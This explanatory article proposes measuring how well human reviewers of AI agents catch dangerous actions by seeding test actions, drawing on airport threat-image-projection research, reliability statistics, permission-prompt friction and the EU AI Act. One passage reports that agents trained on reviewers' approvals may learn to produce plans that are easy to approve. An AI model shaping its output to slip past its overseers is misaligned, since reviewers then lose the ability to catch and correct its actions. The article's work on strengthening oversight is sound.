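Airports test how much their security officers catch instead of relying on the officers' own opinion. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the pictures of real bags. If the officer reports the item, the system shows that it was a test, and the officer inspects the bag again without it. If the officer doesn't report it, the system records a miss. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied an airport where 2.9% of images contained a false threat.

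Seeded actions could work the same way for agents. The software would record the reviewer's answer, immediately notify them that the action was a test, and continue with the real prompts.

False threats are a useful measure only if the officers who catch them also catch real ones. Buser and colleagues compared 474 officers' scores on false threats with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The scores predicted who would catch these items. An earlier study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

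Test items also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 test images. The officers judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Officers who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

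A request to delete a production database during a spelling correction would also be an obvious test, and reviewers who saw it could learn to assume that any request so alarming is a test. To avoid this, designers could base seeded actions on real cases of overreach and replace them regularly.

### How many seeded actions are enough

If a reviewer's true catch rate is H, the standard error of the rate measured with n seeded actions is

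√(H(1 − H) ÷ n)

If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50%, the standard error with 20 seeded actions is about 11 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 28% and 72%. A sample of 20 is enough to disprove an extreme self-forecast. A reviewer who expects to catch 90% and catches 10 of 20 is almost certainly wrong, because someone with a true rate of 90% would do that badly in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples. But 20 actions are too few to rank colleagues or detect a moderate decline. If a reviewer's true rate falls from 60% in the morning to 40% in the evening, 20 seeded actions in each period will often fail to show it.

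Buser and colleagues approached the same problem through reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people. In 1.2 million tests of 728 officers, about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. Reliability changed with the number of tests as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

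r₂ = kr₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many tests. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the airport's figure if 3% of a reviewer's prompts are seeded.

| Seeded actions | Standard error at a 50% catch rate | Reliability | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 0.32 | about 670 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.70 | about 3,300 |
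| 171 | 4 points | 0.80 | about 5,700 |
| 386 | 3 points | 0.90 | about 12,900 |

Buser and colleagues cite advice that a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. At 200 prompts a day, a reviewer would need more than five weeks of daily work to reach 0.8. The reliability figures may not apply to reviewers of agents, who could differ from each other more or less than airport officers do.

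Giving reviewers a break requires much less certainty than making decisions about their jobs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed test items could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If the rule were a break after three misses in a row, any three consecutive test items would trigger it 12.5% of the time for a reviewer who catches half of them, and 73% of the time for one who has fallen to catching 10%. Each mistaken break would take a few minutes. But if 3% of prompts are test items, it takes about 100 prompts to reach three of them, so the rule would work slowly unless the company seeded more test items late in a session.

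A company could also pool many reviewers' results to find when catch rates typically fall, and set everyone's shift length or number of prompts accordingly. Asking reviewers beforehand how many seeded actions they expect to catch would take almost no extra work and would directly test how well they predict their own performance.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of surveillance. Employers could use the scores in performance reviews, and reviewers might then focus on recognising tests. Officers at many European airports have a strong reason to do this, because those who score too low must retrain and pass an examination before they can screen bags again.

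### When friction drives people away

In a position paper that reports no new trial, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities reviewers need. People who supervise automation lose practice at the underlying work and pay less attention, and if developers train agents on reviewers' approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. The researchers want developers to treat reviewers' needs as just as important as the agent's abilities, and employers to provide training, breaks and time for careful work. They recommend combining several remedies, and point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgment fails.

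One objection to a slower prompt is that people will find ways to avoid it. Claude Code, for instance, has a mode that removes permission prompts altogether. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask for approval while the agent works. They warn that each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do, and that no product has a systematic way to narrow it again. Permissions that expire overnight might limit the damage, but they would bring back some of the prompts people wanted to avoid.

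How much escape a design can tolerate depends on how well it works. Suppose friction raises the catch rate from H₀ to H₁ but makes a share s of reviewers switch off all checks. It still catches more dangerous actions overall if

s < 1 − H₀ ÷ H₁

In the meal experiment, people avoided the AI's wrong suggestion 36% of the time without cognitive forcing and 52% of the time with it. If the same rates applied to dangerous agent actions, friction would be worthwhile as long as it led fewer than 31% of reviewers to switch off their prompts. The objection is much weaker if these people switch to an automatic reviewer rather than to no review, since auto mode blocked far more of the obvious dangers than Anthropic's testers did. Limiting friction to a few consequential actions would also give people less reason to switch off their prompts.

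Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene, override or reverse it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its use, so many coding agents will fall outside these duties. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, but a record of caught and missed seeded actions would give a company some evidence of whether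 its reviewers can provide effective oversight.
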